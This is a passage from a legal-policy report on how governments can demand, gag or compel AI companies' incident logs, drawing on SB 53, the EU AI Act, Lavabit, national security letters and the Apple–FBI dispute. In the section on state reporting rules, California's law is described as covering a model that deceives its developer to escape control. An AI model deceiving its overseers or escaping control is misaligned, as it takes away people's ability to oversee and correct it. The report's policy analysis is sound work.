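Under the Act, a company can generally keep its original records if it supplies a copy and swears that the copy is accurate, so it should still have its evidence after a demand. The government's copy is unlikely to become public, however. If the company asks for confidentiality, which protects trade secrets, officials may not disclose the information unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense.

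### State and European reporting rules

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but Congress has not. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar. The EU's AI Act covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. The table compares these rules with the task force's demand.

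| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Retention | Confidentiality | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force statement | "Immediately" | None stated | None stated | Announced October 9, 2026; no statute or stated penalty |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Five years for text redacted from published safety documents; no rule for raw logs | Exempt from public-records requests; yearly anonymized summaries from 2027 | In force since January 1, 2026; fines up to $1 million per violation |
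| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No specific rule for raw logs | Modeled on California's | Takes effect January 1, 2027; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | At least five years for incident documentation under the code | Regulators must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

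Anthropic found the visa applications and its other cases in late September and told the State Department on October 8. That timing would probably have met California's deadline and missed New York's, but neither law appears to cover such an incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, such as harm to more than 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Axios reported that the state laws did not cover the Hugging Face incident either.

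The European code has more categories. A company that signs it should report within two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within 10 days for a death. Follow-up reports should explain the cause and describe the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also demand documents and arrange to examine the model. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in tests, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report them.

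Reports under any of these rules are mainly the company's own account. California's Office of Emergency Services would receive a short statement describing the incident, but would not automatically receive the transcripts. It may pass what it has to the federal government. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, but a summary by the company under suspicion is a weak basis for one.

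### Copies beyond the company and the White House

State subpoenas and private lawsuits are the most promising ways to get copies of the actual logs to someone outside both the company and the national executive. European incident reporting can do the same if the Commission asks for the documents behind a report. State incident reports give a state government only a description of the incident, though this at least records the company's account as of a given date, and preservation demands don't create a copy of anything.

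The new federal proposals would do little to spread the records among more custodians. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each put a new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. None would override stronger state laws, so the states could keep their own reporting systems. The task force has also given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor who kept copies would be a second custodian, but the company would have hired that auditor, and federal officials could subpoena the auditor too.

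Reporting rules have a more basic limitation when the alleged incident never happened, because they apply when a company knows or suspects that its AI has done something wrong. The company in the power-grid example found nothing in its logs, so it would have no incident of its own to report, and no regulator would receive the complete and uneventful records that could clear it. An attorney general could ask for those records, but only after the government had made its accusation.

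A state may have very little time to obtain the logs. It could demand their preservation on the morning after the blackout, but by evening federal officials would be running the company and deciding how to respond. Courts have generally held that a state subpoena cannot force federal officials to produce records. The state would have to go to federal court instead, where the government could raise national security objections. Unless the logs had left the company before the takeover, the state would have to seek them from the same government that made the accusation.

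## Orders to hand over data and keys: the Lavabit case

When a company encrypts its records, a government may demand the keys as well as the files. A demand about one person can then expose everyone whose data the same key protects. The best-known American case of this kind involved Lavabit, an email service in Dallas that Ladar Levison owned and ran. Levison resisted for about six weeks in the summer of 2013 before giving up the keys.

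### From one user's metadata to everyone's keys

Lavabit had more than 400,000 users. It encrypted paying customers' stored messages so that, in theory, only the customer could read them. It also encrypted connections between users and its servers with SSL, then the standard method for secure websites. SSL relies on a public key and a private key. Judge Steven Agee, writing for the appeals court in *In re: Under Seal* (2014), compared the public key to a padlock that anyone can snap shut but only the holder of the private key can open. Lavabit had only five key pairs, one for each mail protocol, and all its users shared them. Anyone with the private keys could read users' traffic as it passed or impersonate Lavabit's servers.

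The FBI wanted information about one user. The courts kept his name secret, but in 2016 the government accidentally left Edward Snowden's email address in a document it released, according to Reason's *When the Feds Leaned on Secure Email Company Lavabit*. Snowden had leaked secret documents about the NSA's surveillance programs.

The first demands were routine. The government's appeal brief, by Boente, Ben'Ary and colleagues (2013), describes a subpoena for billing details on June 8, 2013, and a court order for more account records on June 10. On June 28 a magistrate judge authorized a "pen/trap" device, which records metadata such as senders, recipients and login times but not message content. The order covered one account for 60 days and required Lavabit to provide any technical help the device needed. Levison told FBI agents that day that he would not comply, and the judge promptly issued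 a second order threatening him with contempt.

For the next eleven days, Levison ignored the FBI's requests to talk. On July 9 District Judge Claude Hilton ordered him to come to court in Virginia and explain himself. When agents went to his home on July 11 with a subpoena for the encryption keys, they saw him leave by the back and drive away. They served him that evening.

On July 13 Levison offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000. He would deliver it at the end of the 60 days, or earlier if his schedule allowed, and daily deliveries would cost another $1,500. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data in real time. Agee added that the government could not have checked the accuracy of data from a company so hostile to it.

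Hilton issued a warrant for the keys on July 16. Levison, who came to court that day without a lawyer, agreed to the device but would not surrender the keys. The FBI installed the device, but without the keys it could not pick out Snowden's data from the encrypted traffic. Levison hired new lawyers, who asked Hilton to cancel the warrant. Hilton refused on August 1 and gave Levison until 5 p.m. the next day to hand over the keys.

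On August 2 Levison gave the FBI the keys as an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. On August 5 Hilton imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until the keys arrived in electronic form. Levison left a disk containing them at the FBI's Dallas office on the morning of August 7.

Boente and colleagues write that Levison shut Lavabit down on August 7, whereas The Daily Beast (2013) reported that he announced the closure on Thursday, August 8. He may have switched the service off the day before he announced it. The FBI already had the keys by either date, although people often describe the closure as an alternative to surrendering them.

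### Why the appeals court left the main question open

Lavabit appealed the contempt ruling, and the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, upheld it on April 16, 2014. The court did not decide whether the government had the power to demand the keys, because Lavabit had not properly raised the question before Hilton.

Appeals courts seldom consider arguments that a party did not make to the trial judge. Levison's only objection to the June 28 order was a one-sentence statement that handing over the keys would compromise all the secure traffic on his network. Agee read this as a personal preference, from which Hilton would not have learned that the law might not authorize the order. Lavabit also conceded at the August 1 hearing that the government was entitled to the information. The appeals court could still have corrected a plain error, but Lavabit's lawyers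 never argued that there was one.

Lavabit had challenged the warrant in time, but the appeals court did not consider the warrant. Hilton had based his contempt ruling on both the warrant and the June 28 order, and one valid basis was enough to uphold it. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* concluded that it remained an open question whether and when the government can compel a company to disclose its keys. Neither the government nor a company resisting such a demand can therefore cite the Lavabit ruling as settling that question.

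Levison blamed the pace of the case for his legal mistakes. In an account quoted by Just Security, he wrote that officials served him with papers seven times in the first two weeks. He had no right to a court-appointed lawyer because he was not the suspect, and because the case was secret, he could tell only lawyers why he needed one. Agee was unsympathetic, noting that Levison had never claimed he could not afford a lawyer. A small custodian, such as a storage service that an agent had used or a researcher with a copy of the logs, could easily lose an argument this way, though a large AI company probably would not.

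### The grounds for contesting a demand

A custodian can argue that a demand is too broad. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe what officers may take, and Lavabit argued that its keys would let officers read every user's email. Boente and colleagues replied that a business cannot stop a search by locking its front gate, and that software would filter out other users' data before any person saw it. Hilton accepted this, so the privacy of the other 400,000 users depended on the government's restraint. An AI company would have trouble making the same objection to a demand for all its logs from one night, since any of them might contain evidence of the alleged attack.

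A separate objection to the order was the burden it placed on Lavabit. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed judges to order outsiders to help with an investigation but not to impose unreasonable burdens on them. Abdo, Hauss and colleagues (2013) argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union and ACLU of Virginia* that surrendering the keys would ruin a business that sold security, and that it was unnecessary because Levison had offered to collect the metadata himself. Lavabit's own brief compared the demand to making a hotel install glass doors on its rooms.

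Techdirt's *Lavabit Case Shows Why We Need Tech Literate Judges* reports that the law professor Orin Kerr called this "a really weak argument". He thought it would let any company escape a subpoena by adopting a business model opposed to surveillance. Techdirt answered that Lavabit had built its system to keep out all attackers, and that the order would destroy a lawful business. Kerr later pointed out on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that Lavabit could have changed its keys after the 60 days and billed the government. That would have limited the technical damage, though perhaps not the damage to customers' trust.

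Companies sometimes win by arguing that an order is too burdensome. In 2003 another federal appeals court ruled for a company that sold an emergency service for drivers, because the FBI could not listen in on a car without disabling the service in that car. But copying logs seldom stops a company from operating, so an AI company could probably win only more time or a narrower demand.

A custodian can also argue that no law authorizes the demand. The pen/trap statute requires companies to help with the "installation" of a device that records outgoing data, and with the "installation and operation" of one that records incoming data. On appeal, Lavabit argued that it only had to help attach the device. The government replied that a device that cannot read anything is not operating, which seems the more natural reading, at least of "installation and operation". The appeals court did not decide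 this either. This argument would be much stronger against the Super Intelligence Force's demand for incident reports, which rests on no statute, than against an ordinary subpoena or warrant.

Privilege would protect little of an incident record. A company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but not logs that its machines produce automatically. It also cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court ruled in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that even the sole owner of a company cannot refuse to produce its records on the ground that they would incriminate him.

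### What refusal costs

Hilton's fine ran for about two days, so it could have totaled only about $10,000. Judges can set much larger fines for larger companies. In 2008 the government asked a surveillance court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day for resisting demands for users' data, and Yahoo complied. Federal law also lets a judge jail a witness for up to 18 months for defying a grand jury.

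A company that receives a subpoena usually has to disobey it and be held in contempt before it can appeal. A custodian that plans to do this should first raise every objection with the trial judge.

### Felten's argument that a court order is an insider attack

Some critics, including Hilton, faulted Levison for building a system that obstructed court orders. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered them in Princeton CITP's *A Court Order is an Insider Attack*. He imagined two email companies where an employee copies a user's data, one to give it to the government under a court order and the other to give it to a drug cartel because of a bribe or a threat. The cases differ in the employee's motive and the data's destination, which the companies' software cannot detect. Felten concluded that any technical measure that stops the second employee will also stop the first, and that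 companies have good reason to want such measures. In his view, Lavabit's problem was that its system did not resist insiders well enough.

The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed this argument, but some of his readers disagreed. In a comment under Schneier's *A Court Order Is an Insider Attack* (2013), John Schilling replied that security depends on people and institutions as well as software. Managers who discover that an employee is working for a cartel will try to stop it, with help from the police, but if the employee is obeying a court, they will help and keep it quiet. An alarm that alerts management therefore helps against the cartel but not against the court.

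Another reader, Alon, noted that a corrupt employee usually acts alone or with a few others, so a company could require several people, some from outside the company, to approve any release of data. That would stop most corrupt employees, but a court could still order all the approvers to cooperate. Felten was therefore right that a release of data is the same event in the software whether the employee is corrupt or obeying a court order, but wrong that every defense against corrupt employees must also block court orders.

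In Simple Justice's *When You're A Hacker, Everything Looks Like Code* (2013), the lawyer Scott Greenfield warned that a judge might hold an owner in contempt for having made compliance impossible, even if the owner had good reasons. Courts need evidence to rescue victims, and defendants need it to prove their innocence. Mark Bennett, another lawyer, replied in the comments that jailing someone for failing to do the impossible would be unlawful, and cited *Maggio v. Zeitz*, a 1948 Supreme Court decision on contempt. Greenfield agreed that it would be wrong but thought some judges would do it anyway.

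Bennett seems to have the better legal argument, at least for a system built before any demand arrives. Abdo and colleagues point out that Congress required telephone companies to make their networks easy to tap but chose not to require this of email providers. A custodian who makes records unreadable after receiving a demand would be in far more legal trouble.

Protecting a service against insiders also makes it worse. The computer scientist Dan Wallach wrote in Princeton CITP's *Engineering an insider-attack-resistant email system* that if a provider cannot read its users' mail, it cannot search it for them or filter spam nearly as well. AI companies have a similar problem with logs. Anthropic found its fourth incident by scanning hundreds of millions of transcripts, which it could not have done if its customers alone had held the keys.

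### Applying the case to incident records

When Levison closed Lavabit, he protected email that people would have sent through it later. An incident record describes past events, so closing an AI company would not protect the record. The company would still have its logs, but might have nobody to maintain them or explain them to a court. Destroying the logs to keep them from officials could be a crime, and the company in the power-grid example would also lose evidence it needs for its defense.

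The closure did warn users. In his announcement, Levison said he could not explain his decision and advised them against trusting companies with physical ties to the United States. But such a warning contains no evidence, and the court did not lift the last orders barring him from speaking until June 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*.

Levison relaunched Lavabit in 2017 with three security modes, which The Intercept's *Encrypted Email Service Once Used by Edward Snowden to Relaunch* (2017) lists as Trustful, Cautious and Paranoid. In Paranoid mode the key stays on the user's own device, so Lavabit has no key to surrender. But as Channel Futures' *Ladar Levison's Fight for Digital Privacy* notes, destroying the device destroys the key. This mode protects a record well from being read, but officials who want the record gone could still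 take the encrypted files or the only device that can open them.

Felten's comparison also applies to deletion. Software cannot distinguish an employee who erases a log on official orders from one who erases it to hide a mistake. The defense in both cases is another copy that the employee cannot reach, which encryption does not provide.

The grid company would still have its own evidence after complying with a demand for copies. Its published hashes would partly answer the objection that prosecutors could not check data Levison collected. The company therefore has less reason than Lavabit to resist disclosure altogether. It would do better to seek a narrower demand to protect its customers' privacy, and to insist on keeping the originals.

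Handing over a copy of a key, unlike handing over data, gives the recipient new powers. If one key protects every customer's logs, surrendering it in response to a demand about one customer exposes the logs of all of them, as at Lavabit. A company can reduce this risk by using a separate key for each customer and each day. Surrendering a key that signs logs is worse, because officials could then forge entries in the company's name.

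The usual remedy is to revoke the key, which means publicly declaring it untrustworthy. According to Abdo and colleagues, GoDaddy, which had vouched for Lavabit's website key, revoked it only after the press reported the surrender in October 2013. By then the FBI had held the keys for about two months. Logs that the grid company had already committed to could still be checked, because their hashes do not depend on the signing key. But outsiders would need to know when the key was surrendered to tell which signatures to distrust, and a gag order could stop the company from telling them.

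## Orders not to speak: national security letters and other gags

A court order stopped Ladar Levison from telling Lavabit's users why he was closing the service. The FBI can also gag a company without going to a judge first, by sending it a national security letter. Several recipients have fought these gags, and a few have won, but most could not speak freely until years after the letter arrived.

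### What a letter can demand

A national security letter is a written demand for records, signed by a senior FBI official. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) likens the letters to administrative subpoenas, which government agencies issue themselves, and notes that the letters need no prior approval from a court or grand jury. The official must certify that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying.

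The FBI can use a national security letter to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a phone or internet company. Google maintains that the FBI cannot use a letter to get anything else from it, such as emails, search queries or users' IP addresses. The FBI has sometimes asked for more. In an attachment to one 2004 letter, it sought a customer's web browsing history, online purchases and the IP addresses of everyone the customer had corresponded with.

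Officials therefore could not obtain most AI logs with a letter alone. Prompts, reasoning transcripts and tool responses are content, which requires a warrant or another kind of demand. Courts have not settled whether an AI company is a communications provider. If it is, officials might be able to use a letter to learn whose account had started an agent. Network traces are a harder case because a list of connections looks a lot like what the FBI asked for in 2004. In the power-grid example, officials would also have to allege some foreign involvement, since an attack by an American company's own agents is neither international terrorism nor spying.

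The FBI issued 8,865 national security letters in 2025, down from 10,854 in 2024, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The 2025 letters contained 29,203 requests. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that 7,519 of these requests concerned Americans, 14,004 concerned foreigners, and the other 7,680 sought only basic subscriber information. Neither agency reports how many letters came with a gag, but a federal judge found in 2013 that about 97% of such letters did.

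### How the gag works

A senior FBI official imposes a gag by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security or somebody's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The recipient then cannot reveal that the FBI asked for anything. It can tell its lawyers and the employees whose help it needs to comply, but the gag binds them too. Anyone who breaks the gag to obstruct an investigation can face up to five years in prison.

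The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 set the current rules for contesting a gag. After the Snowden leaks, a presidential review group had recommended that a judge approve each letter in advance. Congress instead changed how judges review the gags, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* explains. A recipient can file its own challenge or notify the government that it objects. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information*, the government then has 30 days to ask a court to keep the gag, which stays in force during the case. The judge "should rule expeditiously" but has no deadline.

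The recipient is unlikely to prove that the gag is unjustified, because the judge has to uphold it if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms. If the government asks, the judge also has to read its evidence in private, without the recipient. As a safeguard, a senior official must sign a statement of specific facts for the court. An official who was helping to stage an incident would have to put the lie in writing, although the public might not see it for years.

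The Act also led the FBI to adopt a procedure for reviewing a gag three years after it opens a full investigation and again when the investigation closes. Google publishes each letter once it is free to do so, and a February 2025 copy of its list has 20 letters whose gags the FBI lifted between May and October 2024. Those gags had lasted between seven months and 13 years, with a median of about 3.2 years. The median probably understates the usual length, because the list excludes gags still in force.

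### What companies have won in court

The table shows how the best-known challenges ended.

| Recipient | Start of the dispute | What it won | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Merrill, owner of the internet company Calyx | Letter in 2004 | The right to name himself in 2010 and to reveal the whole letter in 2015; the FBI dropped its demand for the records in 2006 | More than 11 years |
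| Internet Archive, a digital library | Letter in November 2007 | The FBI withdrew the letter and let the Archive discuss it | About five months |
| Internet Archive | Letter in August 2016 | Permission to publish the letter, and a correction to the FBI's standard text | Less than four months |
| CREDO Mobile and Cloudflare | Letters in 2011 and 2013 | Permission to identify themselves, but they lost their constitutional challenge in 2017 | More than five years for CREDO, about four for Cloudflare |
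| Twitter | Refusal in 2014 to let it publish exact numbers | Nothing | More than nine years |

One of Merrill's lawyers, Jaffer (2015), writes in *A Decade-Old Gag Order, Lifted* that Merrill doubted the FBI's investigation was legitimate and wondered whether even asking the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) for advice would violate the gag. Victor Marrero, a federal judge in New York, struck down the statute in 2004 and, after Congress amended it, ruled against it again in 2007.

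In December 2008 the Second Circuit (2008), the federal appeals court for New York and two nearby states, upheld most of Marrero's decision. It ruled that judges could not treat the FBI's certification as conclusive, and it objected that recipients had to start a lawsuit themselves. Georgetown Law's *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008) describes the court's solution, a "reciprocal notice" procedure in which the recipient might have ten days to object and the government 30 days to go to court. The judges suggested another 60 days for finishing the case, for a maximum of about 100 days in total. Congress later adopted the 30-day deadline for going to court but not the 60-day deadline for finishing the case.

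Merrill remained under the gag after winning that case. He could not tell the customer about the letter until 2014, as emptywheel's *John Doe Ungagged* notes. He still could not reveal what the FBI had asked for, so he sued again. On August 28, 2015, Marrero ruled that the government had no good reason to keep this secret (Southern District of New York, 2015). Other agencies had already disclosed much the same information, the ABA Journal reports. Marrero delayed the ruling's effect for 90 days so the government could consider an appeal, and the gag ended on November 30.

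The Internet Archive got results much faster because the FBI withdrew its letter. The Archive had sued within weeks, arguing that it was a library and that Congress had partly exempted libraries from these letters. A withdrawal helps the recipient but sets no precedent. In the 2016 dispute, the Archive pointed out that the FBI's letter misstated the right to challenge a gag, describing rules that Congress had replaced the year before. The FBI agreed to send corrections to other recipients, possibly thousands of them.

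CREDO, a phone company, and Cloudflare, an internet security company, asked the courts to strike down the system. A federal judge in California did so in 2013 but suspended her ruling during the appeal, and Congress then changed the law. In July 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the revised version. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for restrictions on speech, and found that the law met this test because the FBI has to justify each gag and a judge can review it. A company that receives a letter today might therefore defeat its own gag, but it would have trouble challenging the whole system.

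Companies may publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad ranges. Google, for example, reported 500–999 national security letters for the second half of 2023. Twitter wanted to publish exact figures for the second half of 2013, including any zeros. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the government could forbid this because exact figures might show foreign adversaries which services the government was watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, when the figures were ten years old.

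### Gags that judges issue

Officials who want the content of a customer's messages or files normally get a warrant under the Stored Communications Act. Section 2705(b) of that law lets a judge order the provider not to tell anyone about the demand. The judge must have reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee, cause the loss of evidence or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. The gag can last as long as the judge considers appropriate.

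These orders are common. According to the Congressional Record (2026), Representative Scott Fitzgerald, a Republican, told the House that Google received more than 24,000 subpoenas in the second half of 2024 and that nearly all the demands he was describing came with a secrecy order. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, called the process "little more than a simple box-checking exercise". He added that Justice Department policy limits the orders to three years, but that the department can ignore the policy at will.

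Courts have recently become stricter about who decides whether a gag is justified. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled for X, formerly Twitter, against an "omnibus" gag order, which had let prosecutors attach the same gag to later subpoenas after deciding for themselves that the legal conditions were met. The court held that a judge must make that decision.

Contesting a gag doesn't usually postpone the demand for records. In January 2023 Twitter received a warrant for Donald Trump's account, along with a 180-day gag, and wanted the court to rule on its objection to the gag before it handed anything over. The judge refused, then fined the company $350,000 for missing her deadline by a few days, and the appeals court upheld the fine. Officials could easily be studying an AI company's logs while the company was still contesting a gag.

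On August 31, 2026, the House passed the NDO Fairness Act, which would limit most of these gags to 90 days at a time. The judge would have to read the underlying demand and explain in writing why disclosure was likely to cause harm. A provider that contested a gag would get 72 hours before it had to hand over the records, unless the court changed that period. Microsoft strongly endorses the bill in *House passes historic reforms to rein in secret surveillance*. Senators Chris Coons and Mike Lee introduced the U.S. Senate's *NDO Fairness Act of 2026* (2026) in January. The House has passed versions of this reform twice before, but neither became law. The bill would not change the rules for national security letters.

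Some of the support came from members of Congress whose own phone records had been obtained in secret. Jack Smith, the special counsel who investigated Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, got the records along with orders that stopped the phone companies from telling the members. Fitzgerald said the members could not learn of this for nearly two years. Raskin replied that Smith had followed the law and had good reason to fear that Trump would pressure witnesses. Either way, a secrecy order can keep information from the legislators who are supposed to oversee the executive.

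Section 2705(b) covers demands for customers' data, so it would probably apply to logs from a customer's agent running on the grid company's machines. The company's own tests have no customer, so officials would need another basis for a gag. An ordinary grand jury subpoena would not be enough, because the federal rules impose no duty of secrecy on witnesses. Officials may ask for silence anyway. Law360's *Dems Call Subpoenas' Secrecy Request 'Abuse Of Authority'* reports that Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal want an investigation of federal subpoenas that contained nondisclosure provisions and threatened legal consequences. A small custodian without a specialist lawyer might well obey a request that it could legally ignore.

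### Warrant canaries

A company can try to get around a gag with a warrant canary, a regular statement that it has received no secret orders. If an order arrives, the company stops making the statement, and readers can infer that it received one. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, publishes a table that could work this way. It lists "None" for national security requests in every half-year from 2020 to June 2025.

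No American court has ruled on whether dropping a canary violates a gag. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that the government can sometimes forbid speech but can hardly ever force someone to lie, so it cannot make a company keep publishing a false statement. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging service Signal, wrote that every lawyer he had asked expected a court to treat removing a canary like announcing the order. They may be right, since a company that sets up a signal in advance and then uses it has deliberately told people something. *Twitter v. Garland* doesn't support the use of canaries either, because Twitter lost the right to report zeros as well as other numbers. Australia went further in 2015 by making it a crime to reveal whether or not a warrant for a journalist's data exists.

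Readers may learn little from even a lawful canary. Riseup, an email service popular with activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016, and some users feared mass surveillance. In February 2017 it explained that it had received two sealed warrants, for accounts connected to an extortion scheme and to ransomware. A canary can also lapse because an employee forgets to renew it or a lawyer gets nervous. Several groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, ran a website that tracked canaries but closed it in 2016, partly because changes to them were hard to interpret.

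A warrant canary would add little in the power-grid example, where everyone already knows that officials have taken over the company, and the new managers could keep renewing it. It would be more useful at an outside custodian, such as a cloud provider or an auditor, where a lapse could be the first sign that officials had sought the custodian's copy of the logs. But a canary that the auditor renewed every six months would be far too slow.

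### How delay defeats a successful challenge

Suppose the grid company receives a gag on the morning after the blackout and objects the same day. If it only sends a notice, the government has 30 days to apply to a court, and the company must stay silent until the judge rules. Even on the timetable the Second Circuit proposed, this could take three months. The officials need the gag to last only until they have control of the company and the public has accepted their reasons.

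Officials relaxed their June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days. If a gag had come with that order and Anthropic had objected immediately, the government would still have had 12 days to apply to a court when it relaxed the restrictions.

Gag orders have already silenced people who wanted to influence a vote in Congress. In 2005 four Connecticut librarians received a letter demanding information about the use of a library computer. That September, a judge ruled that they could identify themselves while Congress was debating whether to renew the Patriot Act, which had expanded the FBI's power to issue such letters. The government appealed, and the gag stayed in place. President Bush signed the renewal in March 2006, and the government dropped its fight for the gag a few weeks later. Merrill was also under a gag during the debate. In an anonymous article that Jaffer quotes,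 he wrote that he would otherwise have contacted members of Congress. Lawmakers also had inaccurate figures, because for three years the FBI had underreported to Congress how many requests it made.

Courts can work much faster when they want to. A company that files its own challenge instead of sending a notice can ask for an emergency hearing within days. Its case would also be stronger than Merrill's if it had logs that contradicted a public accusation. But a judge who sees only the government's evidence during an apparent attack on the country is unlikely to lift the gag that week. A late ruling would matter more if the emergency measures were still in force or someone was on trial for the attack.

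### Publishing the log without mentioning the demand

A gag on a demand does not necessarily cover the records themselves. The U.S. Code provides for an order that bans disclosing the "existence or contents" of the FBI's request. The grid company's logs existed before any request, so on a literal reading the company could publish them if it did not mention the FBI. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), when it ruled that Florida could not permanently stop a reporter from revealing information he had learned on his own before he told it to a grand jury.

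The company would be taking a serious risk, though. If it published logs an hour after agents arrived, a prosecutor could argue that the timing revealed the demand or that the company meant to obstruct the investigation. The Stored Communications Act also generally bars communications providers from publishing the contents of customers' messages without consent. And if the government classified the information in the logs, the company might have a separate duty to keep it secret.

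The company would be in a better position if, before the gag, it had promised to release certain logs after any major accusation, published them routinely, or given copies to someone else, such as an auditor. A gag binds the recipient and the people the recipient tells in order to comply. An auditor who already had the logs could therefore publish them, if its contract with the company allowed it, until officials served it with a gag too.

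A gag does not affect the hashes that the grid company published before receiving it. If a court lifted the gag three years later, the company could release the logs, and the hashes would show that they had not been altered in the meantime. The company would have to keep the files until then, however, and some of the gags on Google's list lasted more than a decade.

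## Orders to write and sign software: the Apple–FBI dispute and hardware attestation

Besides imposing a gag order, a government may want to make a company create something, such as software or a signed statement. In early 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to write and sign software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. The dispute is the closest American courts have come to deciding whether they can order such work. Hardware attestations depend on the same kind of signature, so the dispute bears on whether officials could make a chip manufacturer help them forge an attestation.

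### The San Bernardino phone

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and injured 22 others. Both died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The FBI had Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C, but not its passcode. It had a search warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, the county health department that employed him. The last cloud backup dated from October 19, and investigators hoped the phone held later messages.

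The US Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) explains why the FBI could not simply guess the phone's passcode. The phone decrypted its files with a combination of the passcode and a 256-bit key built into that phone, so the guessing had to happen on the phone itself. The software imposed a one-minute wait after the fifth wrong guess and an hour's wait after the ninth. After the tenth, it would probably erase the key material, making the data permanently inaccessible. Without these features, the hardware would still limit each guess to about 80 milliseconds, by Apple's published figure, so the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, or a million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

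On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the US District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI search the phone, after hearing only from the government. Her *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* called for software that would disable the auto-erase feature, let the FBI submit passcode guesses electronically, and add no delays between them. The software would run in the phone's temporary memory and carry the phone's unique identifier so that it worked only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone and the software on its own premises while the FBI sent guesses remotely. Apple had five business days to object.

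The FBI needed Apple to sign the software as well as write it. When an iPhone starts, its processor checks for Apple's signature and does not run software without it, so the FBI could not have used software it wrote itself unless Apple signed it.

### What each side argued

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The main precedent was *New York Telephone* (1977), which Lavabit's supporters also cited. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI record dialed numbers. Judges take three factors from the case: how close the company is to the matter under investigation, how heavy a burden the order imposes, and how necessary the company's help is.

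On the first factor, the US government (2016) argued that Apple was not a bystander, because it controlled what software iPhones could run long after it sold them and had deliberately designed the barriers blocking the search. Apple (2016) replied that it did not own the phone or have access to the data, whereas the phone company owned the lines criminals had been using.

Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government thought this was trivial for a company with annual revenue of more than $200 billion, and it offered to pay. It also cited a 1980 case in which an appeals court upheld an order requiring a phone company to program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple answered that phone companies already used such tracing, and that in a similar case the programming had taken less than a minute.

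The more serious dispute over the burden was about later cases. FBI Director James Comey had told Congress that he would "of course" seek similar orders in future cases. An Apple engineer said the company could adapt the finished software to another phone of the same model within minutes. The government responded that a thief could not use the software on other phones, because changing the phone identifier in the software would invalidate Apple's signature. Both claims could be true, since a thief could not have replaced the signature, but Apple could easily have signed a version for another phone and would have had little excuse for refusing the next order.

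Apple also invoked the First Amendment, arguing that writing code is expression and that signing this code would mean endorsing software it considered dangerous. The government replied that the code was functional, that nobody outside Apple would see it, and that the public would understand Apple was acting under an order. The law professor Neil Richards, in *Apple's "Code = Speech" Mistake* (2016), also thought the argument went too far, because if all code counted as speech, companies could raise constitutional objections to much ordinary regulation.

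In a footnote, the government suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead, if it preferred, which would take less work from its programmers. The government cited the Lavabit ruling, although that court had not decided whether the government could demand keys. Apple treated the footnote as a threat. It had some reason to, since the FBI could have used the key to sign software for any iPhone without asking Apple again.

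### The New York ruling and the FBI's withdrawal

On February 29 a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (Orenstein, 2016), which concerned a methamphetamine dealer's iPhone. This should have been an easier case for the government because the phone ran an older version of Apple's software. Apple could unlock it without writing a new operating system, and had given such help at least 70 times before.

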